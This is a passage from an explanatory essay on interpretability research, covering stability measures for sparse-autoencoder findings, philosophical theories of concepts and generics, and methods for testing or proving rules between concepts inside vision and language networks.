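| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in how well people predict the network |

People may find an explanation clear and persuasive even though its importance scores are wrong. A finding may also be stable but explain only a small part of the network's behaviour.

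One measure of stability is cross-seed agreement, the average similarity between the sets of features found with each pair of seeds. If three seeds give similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, which does not show that two seeds agree closely and the third differs from both. Barez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report which findings appear with every seed and which do not.

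Hyperparameter sensitivity measures how much a result depends on settings such as the size of an SAE:

(highest result − lowest result) / average result.

The same probe can look stable or fragile depending on where the accuracy scale starts. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 under three settings. Its sensitivity, the range divided by the mean, is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If guessing would score 0.5, subtracting that from each result leaves 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the sensitivity rises to 0.2/0.3, or 0.67.

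Paraphrase consistency applies to the effect s of an intervention when researchers reword an input without changing its meaning. For each input it is

1 − Var(s)/E[s²],

and researchers average this over the inputs. Effects of 0.9 and 0.3 on two wordings have a variance of 0.09 and a mean square of 0.45, which gives 0.8. Effects of 0.4 and −0.4 give 0. But effects of 0.001 and 0.001 give a perfect 1, although the part does almost nothing.

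A result can be perfectly stable and still be empty. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. A simplified model of a system should predict its own future. A "model" that turns every state into zero does this perfectly, and it passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed on all of them when the researchers also required it to preserve some information about the original system.

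Barez and colleagues admit that their measures are not the only reasonable ones and that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. Measuring all five dimensions takes substantial resources, human studies are slow and subjective, and a method that does well on one task may do badly on another. Researchers must also decide which changes "should not affect" a finding, which is clear for a new random seed but may be wrong for a new scoring metric.

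### Guarantees for a measurement

Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, look for conditions under which a verdict is certain to survive a change. They study the directions that an SAE learns and count a true feature v as recovered if some learned direction a has a cosine similarity of at least t with it, ignoring sign. Suppose a second SAE has a direction a′ close to a. If all these vectors have length one, the similarity to v can differ between a and a′ by at most the distance e between them. So if c is the similarity in the first SAE,

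c − e ≥ t

guarantees that the second SAE recovers the feature too. With c = 0.97, t = 0.90 and e = 0.05, the new similarity is at least 0.92. With e = 0.10 it could be as low as 0.87, so there is no guarantee, though the feature may well survive.

They also study a measure of how much of a network's limited space each feature takes up. In earlier work they had ignored features with short weight vectors, and the total fell as much as 24.8 percent short of the number of dimensions it should equal. With every vector included, it was within 0.3 percent. The measure can also jump when a vector shrinks to zero, but adding a small constant λ to the formula removes the jump. For a related score, called ridge leverage, they prove that a change of size h in the weights can change the score by at most 3√3h/(8√λ), and that the factor 3√3/8 is the smallest possible. If λ and h are both 0.01, the limit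 is about 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The recovery guarantee assumes that researchers know the true features, which they do only in artificial data. It also requires the second SAE, so researchers can't use it to predict what retraining will do. On artificial copies with a little added noise, it certified many features as recovered, all correctly. For SAEs trained with different seeds, it certified none. Even two stages of a single training run were too far apart for the guarantee, because the directions near each feature typically moved by more than 20 degrees, while most features were within 5 degrees of the threshold.

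The same experiment shows how much an arbitrary threshold can matter. With t = 0.8, each of three fully trained SAEs recovered 97 or 98 percent of the true features. With t = 0.927, they recovered between 22 and 33 percent, and 55 percent of the features were recovered with some seeds but not others. The average similarity to the true features differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds, but many features were so close to the higher threshold that slight changes in similarity moved them across it.

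### Passing every check with the wrong concept

Passing a null test does not establish what a feature does. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also tested a common way of naming SAE features in language models, which labels each feature with the next word that is most over-represented when it fires. The null test rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features. But removing a feature that had passed specifically harmed the prediction of its named word in only 45 percent of cases. For control features that were about as active, the figure was 0.5 percent, so the names carry real information. Some of the other 55 percent may have had backups elsewhere in the network, or effects too small to detect.

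If the driving network brakes for upright figures, a feature for "upright figure" could pass the removal test and all the other checks, and the engineers would still be wrong to call it "pedestrian". These checks compare a finding with other runs, networks and analyses, but none of them uses knowledge about pedestrians. The engineers know, for example, that a pedestrian is always a person and usually has a visible head, and they could test whether the network's internal states are consistent with these facts.

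## Should a test look for typical associations or for necessary rules?

A pedestrian is always a person but only usually has a visible head, so the two links need different tests. The driving network's "pedestrian" state can correctly be on while its "head" state is off, as when someone is behind a tall van. But if "pedestrian" is on while "person" is off, even once, one of the two states is wrong or the engineers have misread it. A test for typical associations measures how often two states occur together, while a test for necessary rules looks for a single case that breaks the link. Which test is appropriate depends partly on what a concept is.

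### Definitions, prototypes and theories

The oldest answer is that a concept is a definition. For example, someone is a bachelor if and only if he is an unmarried man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), this classical theory is attractive because the same conditions explain how people learn a concept, how they apply it and what it refers to. If the theory were right, the engineers could write down the definition of a pedestrian and check each condition.

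But hardly anyone has produced a definition that others accept. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged this definition in 1963, and after dozens of papers philosophers still haven't agreed on a replacement. The Encyclopedia of the Mind lists vague concepts such as "bald" and "short" among the difficulties, since they have no sharp boundary. The classical theory also doesn't explain why people find apples more typical of fruit than plums and are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit, since apples and plums would meet any definition of fruit equally well.

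Prototype theory, which owes much to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, handles such cases better. Under this theory, something falls under a concept if it has enough of the concept's typical properties, none of which has to be essential. Apples have more of the typical properties of fruit than plums do. However, if a surgeon altered a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, would say it was still a dog. The theory also has trouble with combined concepts. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, although they don't expect this of pets or of fish in general, so they can't have built the prototype of "pet fish" from those of "pet" and "fish". People also understand "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday", even though it has no prototype.

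The pet fish problem also affects the view that activations are sums of concept directions. Adding a direction for "pet" to one for "fish" doesn't by itself produce anything for "brightly coloured". If a network associates pet fish with bright colours, that association must come from something other than the sum.

On a third view, a concept is a position in a web of beliefs and inferences, like a term in a scientific theory. Psychologists call this the theory theory. It explains why the altered dog is still a dog, because even a child's simple theory of animals makes being a dog depend on something other than looks. Its weakness is that every belief in the web seems to help determine the concept. Two people who believe different things about dogs would have different concepts of a dog, and one person's concept would change after reading a book about dogs. Anyone who tests a network's concepts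 by their connections therefore has to decide which connections matter.

Researchers have not settled on any one of these accounts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how they have gradually come to accept that people use prototypes, remembered examples and theories side by side. People may rely on the prototype to sort things quickly and on the theory to reason carefully. If so, both kinds of test can be right for the same concept, and the engineers have to choose between them for each link.

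### What "birds fly" means

Everyday language makes this choice harder because it often leaves out "all" and "usually". Sentences such as "birds fly" and "dogs are mammals", called generics, express a generalisation without specifying how many members of the group it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* shows that whether a generic is true depends little on how many members fit it. "Dogs are mammals" seems to require that every dog is a mammal, but "ducks lay eggs" is true even though only adult females do. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", which is true of about 1 percent of ticks, but reject "humans are right-handed", which is true of more than 90 percent of humans.

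*Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) sorts generics by the kind of link they express. In a defining link, the property is essential to the concept, as in "stars produce radiation". In a principled link, people see the property as inherent to the kind but allow exceptions, as in "birds can fly". A penguin doesn't refute this link, because a bird that can't fly is still a bird. The remaining links are merely statistical, as in "cars have radios".

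Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The Language of Generalization*, explain much of this with prevalence alone. In their model, a generic is true if the share of the group with the property is above some threshold. The sentence doesn't specify the threshold, so listeners infer it from what they know of other groups. In most kinds of animal, either no members lay eggs or about half do, so "robins lay eggs" puts robins in the second group. "Robins are female" is uninformative because about half of almost every kind is female. The model is good at predicting which generics people accept, but it doesn't explain why people think airplanes have wings because they are airplanes, but don't think they have passengers for that reason.

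Findings in interpretability are often generics too, such as "this neuron responds to dogs". In experiments with unfamiliar animals, people were often willing to accept a generic when only 50, 30 or even 10 percent of the animals had the property. Other people, who were given the generic, often estimated that close to 100 percent had it. If the same holds for generics about neural networks, an engineer could write "this feature fires on pedestrians" about a feature that fires on only half of them, and readers would assume that it fires on nearly all.

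Generics in ordinary text also give reason for caution about extracting rules from it. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) collected generics from websites and Reddit. They added "all", "most" or "some" to each and checked which word made the rest of the sentence most probable according to a language model. "All" and "most" each came out on top about 40 percent of the time, and "some" about 18 percent. These figures reflect the model's predictions rather than the facts, but they suggest that nearly a fifth of generics don't describe even a majority.

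### Four animals and a thousand pictures

A small table shows the difference between a rule and an association:

| Animal | Bird | Has feathers | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penguin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bat | No | No | Yes |

"Birds have feathers" holds in every row. "Birds fly" holds for two of the three birds, and the penguin is the exception. The bat isn't a bird, so it isn't an exception to either claim. It would refute only the reverse claim, that everything that flies is a bird.

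Half the animals in this table are awkward cases, so being a bird and flying are even negatively correlated (−0.33). In a realistic collection the awkward cases are rare. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 pictures, of which 100 show birds, 400 show other animals and 500 show objects. Of the birds, 95 can fly and 5 are penguins. The only other things that can fly are 5 bats. For two yes-or-no properties A and B, the correlation is

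r = (P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)) / √(P(A)(1 − P(A)) P(B)(1 − P(B))).

For birds and flying this is (0.095 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.94. Here are three links compared:

| Link | Correlation | Birds that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Birds have feathers | 1.00 | 0 |
| Birds fly | 0.94 | 5 |
| Birds are animals | 0.33 | 0 |

Feathers and flight both score very high, and a little noise in the probes could easily hide the gap between them. "Birds are animals" has no exceptions either, but it scores lowest because most of the animals aren't birds. Correlation is also the same in both directions, so it can't show that every bird is an animal but not every animal is a bird. Only the last column separates the rules from the association.

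Similarity scores have the same weakness. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, used a measure based on people's judgments of which of three things is the odd one out. On this measure, the similarity to "bird" is 0.95 for an eagle, 0.92 for a bee, 0.87 for a gazelle and 0.82 for a penguin. Any cutoff low enough to include the penguin also includes the bee and the gazelle.

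An apparent exception to a rule may be a labelling mistake or a probe error, so someone has to check each one. Finding no exceptions doesn't prove the rule. Every bird in the collection had feathers, but a plucked chicken is a bird without any. Before running the test, the engineers have to decide whether the rule means that every bird has feathers, which is false, or that every species of bird grows them.

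### What language models pick up

Rodriguez and colleagues used their similarity scores to find out whether language models extend a property to the members of a category or to whatever resembles it. They asked the models questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. The made-up word kept the models from relying on remembered facts. The item belonged to the category in half of the 4,032 pairs, and the nonmembers in the other half included many lookalikes.

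The four models, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, answered correctly for 79 to 85 percent of the pairs, so membership mattered. Similarity also mattered, and its rank correlation with the probability of "yes" was 0.59 to 0.68. Some correlation would appear even in a model that relied on membership alone, because members tend to resemble their category. But more similar pairs also got more "yes" answers among both members and non-members, considered separately.

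They then ran an interchange test, using a learned rotation to find the part of the activations that carries the judgment "B is a kind of A". Swapping this part between questions changed the answer as predicted in 80 to 85 percent of cases. On a harder set of only atypical members and similar non-members, the figure was 63 to 67 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category membership and similarity are entangled inside the models. The models may also make more mistakes on the harder pairs, which would lower the score wherever they store the judgment.

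A model may be right to treat penguins and robins differently here. "Birds are daxable" is a generic statement and may allow exceptions, just as "birds fly" does not imply that penguins fly. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people also extend new properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. Saying yes to the bee is a mistake on any reading, but hesitating over the penguin is a mistake only if "birds" means "all birds".

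Other experiments have tested whether models separate properties that are inherent to a kind ("principled") from those that are merely common ("statistical"). In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) had 84 people rate 208 generic statements from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and still averaged 2.6 when the sentence began "Because they are airplanes". The same addition lowered the rating for airplanes having passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. The "because" ratings separated principled from statistical properties almost as well after the researchers adjusted for how common people thought each property was.

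Hu and colleagues tested six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, by measuring the cosine similarity between each model's representations of the thing and of the property. Principled properties scored higher, but most of the difference disappeared after the same adjustment, so the similarity mainly reflected how common the property was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same rating questions as the people. After the adjustment, GPT-3.5's ratings barely separated the two kinds of property (t = 2.05), and GPT-4's separated them clearly (t = 5.18).

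Hu and colleagues take this as proof that a model can learn the distinction from language. But they changed the method along with the model, measuring cosine similarities in BERT and asking GPT-4 directly. A cosine similarity is a single number and could miss a distinction that BERT encodes in some other way, and GPT-4's internal similarities might track prevalence just as BERT's do. The result shows that GPT-4 can draw the distinction when asked, but it doesn't show that the distinction can be found in GPT-4's activations.

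A model also needs to treat "usually" differently from "always" when it draws conclusions. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", we can reasonably infer that Tweety flies, but we must withdraw this if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. In a deduction, no extra premise can remove a conclusion. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of this kind. On the least controversial patterns, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, gave the experts' answer 96.5 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50 percent. Among models that scored above 75 percent, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 11 points on average. In some of the wrong answers, the models had treated a generic statement such as "birds fly" as a universal claim or required a strict proof.

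They also asked matched questions about the simplest pattern. These are the averages over all 28 models:

| Premises | Question | Right answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Is it reasonable to infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does this follow deductively? | No | 25.1% |
| All cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does this follow deductively? | Yes | 74.8% |

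Models that did better on the first question tended to do worse on the second (correlation −0.68). They may have treated "cats" as "all cats" or ignored the word "deductively". A tendency to answer yes can't be the whole explanation, because the models correctly rejected the inference 87 percent of the time when the premises stated that the individual was an exception. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current ones. Asking both questions is still a good design, because a researcher who asked only the first would have thought that most of the models understood generics.

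Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, studied how category-based inferences develop during training. They invented eight entities and arranged them in a family tree with three levels, in which each branch had properties that all its members shared. Then they mixed sentences stating these facts into the ordinary training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. All the names and properties were made-up words. One entity also had an extra property P, which the text never mentioned in connection with its closest relative, E. The measure was

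advantage = log p(P | E) − average of log p(Cᵢ | E),

where the Cᵢ are extra properties of more distant entities. An advantage of 0.69 means that the model gives P about twice the probability of a typical Cᵢ.

The models did favour P, although nobody had told them that the categories existed. When the researchers left out the shared properties, P's advantage disappeared. Grouping the activations by similarity recovered the whole tree in a model with 1 billion parameters. The advantage increased with the amount of ordinary training a model had already had, but decreased with model size among models trained on the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models have less need for categories because they can memorise each fact separately. The larger models did memorise the facts faster, which is consistent with this explanation.

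This experiment tests only associations. The text doesn't determine whether E has property P, so expecting E to have it is a sensible guess rather than a correct answer. Because the family tree had no exceptions, the results also can't distinguish a model that learned "relatives usually share properties" from one that learned "relatives always share properties".

### When each kind of test fits

Association tests suit categories without an agreed boundary, which includes most everyday ones. The engineers may be unable to define "pedestrian" precisely enough to settle every case involving a scooter or wheelchair. They can still check that the "pedestrian" state tends to occur with heads, legs and pavements, and compare the strength of these associations with their strength in annotated pictures. A good driving network needs such associations, because a head above a parked car should raise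 its estimate that a pedestrian is there. If the engineers required every pedestrian to have a visible head, they would fail a good network and might reward one that misses people whose heads are hidden behind vans.

Association tests can give a high score to a network that gets all the unusual cases wrong. If 1 pedestrian in 1,000 is lying in the road, a self-driving car's network could detect none of them and its correlation score would hardly change, but the car must still avoid hitting them.

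Rule tests suit fields in which people have fixed the meaning of a term or decided to allow no exceptions. In geometry every square is a rectangle, so a network that represents something as a square but not as a rectangle is wrong, even if it rarely does so. If a law makes people adults at 18, someone a month short of that age is still legally a minor. A safety constraint such as "never accelerate towards a pedestrian" also allows no exceptions. When a network fails a rule test, engineers have a particular case to investigate, whereas a correlation of 0.94 doesn't identify one.

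However, someone has to state the rule, and the shortage of good definitions suggests that this will often be difficult. The rule may be wrong. For example, a test for "every bird flies" would penalise a network that correctly treats penguins as flightless birds. The rule's terms may also be vague, such as "towards" when applied to a pedestrian at the edge of the road.

A rule test doesn't need a complete definition, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Gettier's cases show that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, but few philosophers doubt that what a person knows must be true. Similarly, the engineers can be sure that every pedestrian is a person without being able to say exactly which people are pedestrians. A partial rule like this can reveal an error, but a network that satisfies it may still classify the wrong people as pedestrians.

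A network may pass one kind of test and fail the other. If its "pedestrian" state has all the usual associations but is sometimes on while "person" is off, the states may be tracking resemblance. The engineers should then check for errors on unusual pedestrians and lookalikes, such as children in costumes and shop mannequins. If instead "pedestrian" is never on without "person", but a head above a parked car doesn't make "pedestrian" any more likely to be on, the network's categories are consistent on this point, but it may detect people later than it could. The first failure is more direct evidence against a claim that the car is safe around every pedestrian, at least if braking depends on these states.

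### Reading one neuron both ways

Some methods combine the two approaches. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb treat a neuron's activity as a reason for or against believing something about the input. They run a fixed set of inputs through the network and list the neuron's activation on each one in a reasons vector, r. They interpret this vector in three ways.

On the logical reading, the neuron stands for the set of inputs on which r is positive. On the probabilistic reading, it changes how likely each input is. If input k starts with probability b(k), its new probability is

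b′(k) = e^(r(k)) b(k) / Σⱼ e^(r(j)) b(j).

The third reading combines these by measuring how strongly the neuron supports a claim A, such as "the input shows a bird":

D = ½ log( [b′(A)/b′(not A)] / [b(A)/b(not A)] ).

D is positive if the neuron raises the odds of A and negative if it lowers them. One neuron can support several claims to different degrees, which allows for polysemantic neurons. Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding up the neurons' vectors.

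Suppose two neurons respond to the four animals as follows, and each animal starts with a probability of 1/4:

| | Sparrow | Robin | Penguin | Bat | D for "bird" | D for "flies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −2 | 1.82 | 1.05 |

Neuron 1 raises the odds of "bird" from 3 to about 48, so D is ½ log(47.6/3), or 1.38. It is positive for exactly the three birds. Neuron 2 is negative for the penguin, so on the logical reading it stands for "sparrow or robin". Its D is still higher than neuron 1's because it is so negative for the bat. An engineer who ranked neurons by D would therefore choose neuron 2 and could miss that it gets penguins wrong, which is clear from the logical reading.

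Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on several networks, including Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. Changing the five neurons that most strongly supported "positive" and the five that most strongly opposed it reversed 97.9 percent of the model's correct "positive" answers. The equivalent change for "negative" reversed 98.6 percent. These neurons can clearly affect the answer. But the researchers set the supporting neurons to their average minus five or seven times their current value, which may be far outside the normal range, so the reversals are weaker evidence of what the neurons do on ordinary reviews.

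They also propose judging correctness by whether inputs that the network represents similarly "typically" have the same label. To check this, they plotted the activations of a network that reads handwritten digits, and found clusters of the same digit in a late layer but not in the first. A few misplaced digits wouldn't spoil a cluster, so this is a test for typical associations, even though the logical reading could support a stricter test. The logical reading also depends on which inputs the researchers include. If they had left out the penguin, neurons 1 and 2 would have the same meaning, "sparrow or robin".

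## How can rules between concepts be checked inside a network?

The simplest way to check a rule such as "every pedestrian is a person" is to run a driving network on many images and look for an exception. The result covers only the images tested. A proof about a region of activation space would cover every activation in that region, including ones that no test image has produced. A proof about all inputs would cover every image the camera could take. Most of the methods researchers have tried cover only the tested images.

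### A monitor based on fuzzy logic

Probes return values between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary logic works with "true" and "false". Fuzzy logic treats the values as degrees of truth. In the version named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the rule "if A, then B" has the truth value

min(1, 1 − a + b),

where a and b are the truth values of A and B. Suppose that at one spot in an image, "head" has the value 0.9 and "pedestrian" only 0.3. The rule "a head belongs to a pedestrian" then has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.3, or 0.4. With ordinary logic and a cutoff of 0.5, the rule would simply be false. It would also be false for values of 0.55 and 0.45, where the fuzzy result is 0.9, so fuzzy logic separates clear breaches from borderline ones.

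Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) used this idea in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* to find people that an object detector had missed. They trained probes for five body parts (eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle) on the activations of two detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet. At each pixel, their monitor calculates how true it is that any body part there belongs to a person the detector has reported, then subtracts the result from 1 to get an alarm score, which would be 0.6 in the example. To ignore stray pixels, it averages the scores over small squares and uses the highest average as the score for the whole image.

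With one threshold, the monitor caught at least 98 percent of the images in which EfficientDet had missed a large enough part of a person, and at least 60 percent of its alarms were right. Judging from EfficientDet's scores, nearly 60 percent of the images were faulty in this sense, so a monitor that raised the alarm on every image would have done almost as well. The study reports a share of 27.7 percent, but this figure fits only Mask R-CNN's scores. A stricter threshold was more useful because at least 95 percent of its alarms were right, though it may have caught only about a tenth of the faulty images. Given one faulty and one fault-free image, the monitor ranked them correctly about 70 percent of the time for EfficientDet and 63 percent for Mask R-CNN, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

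When Schwalbe and colleagues looked through the lowest-scoring images, they found that EfficientDet tended to miss people whose faces were slightly covered, while Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse the features of people with those of animals and puppets.

The monitor can't catch a detector's miss if the probes also miss the body parts. An "if–then" rule counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so a head value of 0 gives the rule a truth value of 1. This is also why both detectors could score above 0.97 for overall consistency with the rule, since most pixels don't show a body part. The probes were also poor. For EfficientDet, the area a probe shared with the true body part was only 6 to 30 percent of the total area the two covered, so some alarms probably came from probe errors.

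Even a perfect probe would produce some false alarms, because the rule has exceptions. Schwalbe and colleagues state it as "Limbs usually belong to a person", but dogs have legs and eyes too. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) gives a similar requirement for cars, "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", and lists faulty internal logic, poor generalisation and lack of robustness as the three kinds of error that a safety argument must address. A monitor of this kind can check every image the camera takes while the car is driving, but it gives no assurance about images the camera has not yet taken.

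### Proving a rule for a region

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, tried to prove rules of the form "if the network predicts class c, concept 1 is stronger than concept 2" for whole regions of activation space. For example, if a classifier predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" should be stronger than "wings".

They took the concept directions from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which turns both into vectors in the same space. To get a direction for "metallic", they averaged CLIP's vectors for dozens of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The network they wanted to check was ResNet18, an image classifier with its own activation space, so they also fitted a linear map from its activations w to CLIP's:

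z = Mw + d.

The strength of a concept with direction q is the cosine similarity z·q/(‖z‖‖q‖).

To test a rule, a solver searches for a counterexample, which is an activation that meets three conditions: it lies inside a chosen box, with each of its numbers between a lower and an upper limit; the network predicts "truck" for it; and wings are stronger than wheels. The first condition is linear in w. The second is too, because ResNet18's final layer is linear and "truck" only has to score at least as high as every other class. The third is also linear, because the length ‖z‖, which would make it non-linear, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Finding the worst violation is therefore a linear programming problem, for which fast and exact methods exist. Mangal and colleagues needed at most a few seconds per rule.

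Suppose an activation has two numbers, w₁ for the strength of wheels and w₂ for the strength of wings, and the network predicts "truck" whenever 2w₁ ≥ w₂. The rule to check is that wheels are stronger than wings whenever the network predicts "truck". If both numbers can be anything from 0 to 1, the worst counterexample is (0.5, 1), where the network predicts "truck" although wings are stronger by 0.5. If w₁ is instead limited to between 0.7 and 1 and w₂ to between 0 and 0.6, wheels are always stronger by at least 0.1, so the rule holds everywhere in that smaller box. Testing individual points could not establish this, because the box contains infinitely many.

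The real networks did badly on these checks. When Mangal and colleagues checked CLIP itself, the solver found a counterexample for every rule in every box. For ResNet18, they first used the smallest box containing the activations of all the images it classified as trucks, then a box for the correctly classified ones, and then 11 narrower boxes for groups of similar activations. Violations became smaller as the boxes shrank, and different narrow boxes satisfied different rules. In the wider boxes for trucks, "rectangular is stronger than patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels are stronger than coloured eyes" was one of the rules with large violations. Only two of the narrow boxes for trucks satisfied every rule, as did one box for cars, and each of these three contained the activation of a single image.

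ResNet18's activations have 512 numbers, and a box allows every combination of values within its limits, including a vast number that no photograph produces. The solver may have found its counterexamples among those, so these failures don't show that ResNet18 confuses wheels with eyes. Mangal and colleagues say that describing exactly which activations realistic images produce is an open problem.

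The rules came from typical associations. The researchers counted a concept as relevant to a class if annotators had marked it on more than 70 percent of the class's images. They then tried to prove only the comparisons that held on more than 95 percent of the training images. Requiring a strict proof is unreasonable for some of these rules, because a truck photographed from above, for example, may show no wheels.

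### What a proof about directions leaves open

A proof of this kind is about vectors. It applies to wheels and wings only if the vectors represent those concepts, which the proof can't establish.

A rule between two linear probes can be proved for every input even if the probes have learned the wrong concept. Suppose "pedestrian" is on when u·h > 5 and "person" is on when v·h > 4, where h is the activation and u and v are directions of length one. If u and v lie along different lines, the rule "every pedestrian is a person" can't hold for all activations. Starting from any activation with "pedestrian" on, one can move at right angles to u, which leaves "pedestrian" on, until "person" goes off. If u and v are the same direction, the rule holds for every activation, because any number above 5 is also above 4. Engineers could therefore prove the rule by training two probes that had both learned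 "upright figure", but the proof wouldn't show whether either probe detects people lying in the road.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to the concept directions, which they tested on new images. For photographs of trucks, they checked how often concepts that belong to trucks came out stronger than concepts that don't. Most comparisons held consistently, except those involving "text". But they later tried to verify these same comparisons. If wings had come out stronger than wheels on many trucks, either the directions or the classifier could have been at fault, and the test couldn't distinguish between them. Testing the directions on images labelled separately for wheels and wings, regardless of class, would be a more independent check.

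The map between the two networks is another weakness, since it accounted for only about 79 percent of the variance in CLIP's activations on test images. In one case, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship while CLIP classified it correctly, and CLIP's classifier labelled the mapped activation a ship too. This mismatch with CLIP's own result may correctly reflect what ResNet18 represents, which is what the engineers are checking, or it may come from information that the map lost.

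### Searching for images that break a rule

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes searching for counterexamples to a rule among images instead of activations. The method adapts the adversarial attack, a search for a tiny change to an image that makes a network give a wrong answer. An ordinary attack on a stop sign succeeds as soon as the network no longer outputs "stop sign". But the change may also have turned off "red", in which case the network's states are still consistent with the rule "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign". To break the rule, the proposed attack must turn off "stop sign" while "red" and "octagonal" stay on.

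Fuzzy logic gives each rule a truth value that the search can minimise. In Łukasiewicz's version, "A and B" has the value max(0, a + b − 1), so if "red" and "octagonal" are both at 0.9, "red and octagonal" has the value 0.8. If "stop sign" is at 0.1, the rule "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign" has a truth value of 1 − 0.8 + 0.1, or 0.3, and the search would keep changing pixels to lower that value towards 0. An attack can also start from the rule "anything that isn't octagonal isn't a stop sign". This could produce an image that the network still correctly classifies as a stop sign although its "octagonal" state is off, which would never count as a failure in an ordinary attack.

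A broken rule may come from an error in the probe, for instance if the probe still detects "red" after the change has turned the sign grey. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect probes to be easier to attack than the network's logic because probes are noisy. They suggest attacking the output, the concepts and the rule separately and comparing the results. They also prefer probes to CLIP's text directions, which may be too coarse to separate a circle from an octagon. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it is unknown how often such attacks succeed.

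If the search succeeds, the engineers get an image they can look at, which is more useful than an activation that may not correspond to any image. If it fails, they know only that the search found no counterexample near its starting images.

### Building a hierarchy from a table

The methods so far test one rule at a time. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, derives a whole system of rules from a table that records which objects have which attributes. In the table of four animals, the objects are the sparrow, the robin, the penguin and the bat, and the attributes are being a bird, having feathers and flying. An implication such as "bird → has feathers" holds if every object with the first attribute also has the second.

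A formal concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, where no other object has all of those attributes. This table contains four:

| Objects | Shared attributes |
|---|---|
| Sparrow, robin, penguin, bat | None |
| Sparrow, robin, penguin | Bird, has feathers |
| Sparrow, robin, bat | Flies |
| Sparrow, robin | Bird, has feathers, flies |

A concept lies below another if its objects are a subset of the other's. In this ordering, any two concepts have a meet, the largest concept below both, and a join, the smallest concept above both. The meet of "bird" and "flies" contains the sparrow and the robin, and their join contains all four animals. An ordering in which every pair has a meet and a join is called a lattice.

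*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that language models represent each attribute with a direction and a threshold. A word has the attribute if its activation extends far enough along the direction, and a concept is the region where several such conditions hold at once. The region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird" because "eagle" adds conditions to those for "bird". This avoids the difficulty with pairs of linear probes, since one region can lie inside another even when the directions differ.

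Xiong also proves that these directions and thresholds always produce a lattice, but so does any table of yes-or-no answers, including one made with random directions. Evidence for the hypothesis therefore has to come from a match between the model's lattice and real categories.

To look for such a match, Xiong used WordNet, a database that records when one English noun names a kind of another. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, chose attributes for animals, plants, food, events and cognition, and labelled every word with them. In three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the directions recovered these labels with F1 scores of 70 to 83 percent, while random directions scored 45 to 50 percent. Xiong then used the strength of each concept's attributes to predict which concepts are kinds of others. These predictions scored 57 to 77 percent, usually well above a simpler baseline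 that used averages. For plants in Mistral 7B, one of the three models, the baseline did better (60.5 percent against 57.1).

These results show that the activations contain much information about categories, but the results are weak evidence for strict rules. To decide whether A is a kind of B, Xiong takes a weighted average of how well A satisfies B's attributes. One missing attribute lowers the average a little, whereas in formal concept analysis it would exclude A. The example meets also look more like similarity than logic. The meet of "horse" and "zebra" should contain only things that are both, but the top answers were "horse", "pony" and "stallion". For "sparrow" and "robin", they were "sparrow", "robin" and "songbird".

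The study covers a sample of words and uses another language model's opinions as the standard for their attributes. Adding one word can overturn an implication, as "penguin" does to "bird → flies", so the engineers could not conclude from such a table that an implication holds in all cases unless the table listed every case. Xiong also did not intervene on the activations, so the results don't show whether the models use the lattice when they reason.

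### Naming neurons with logical descriptions

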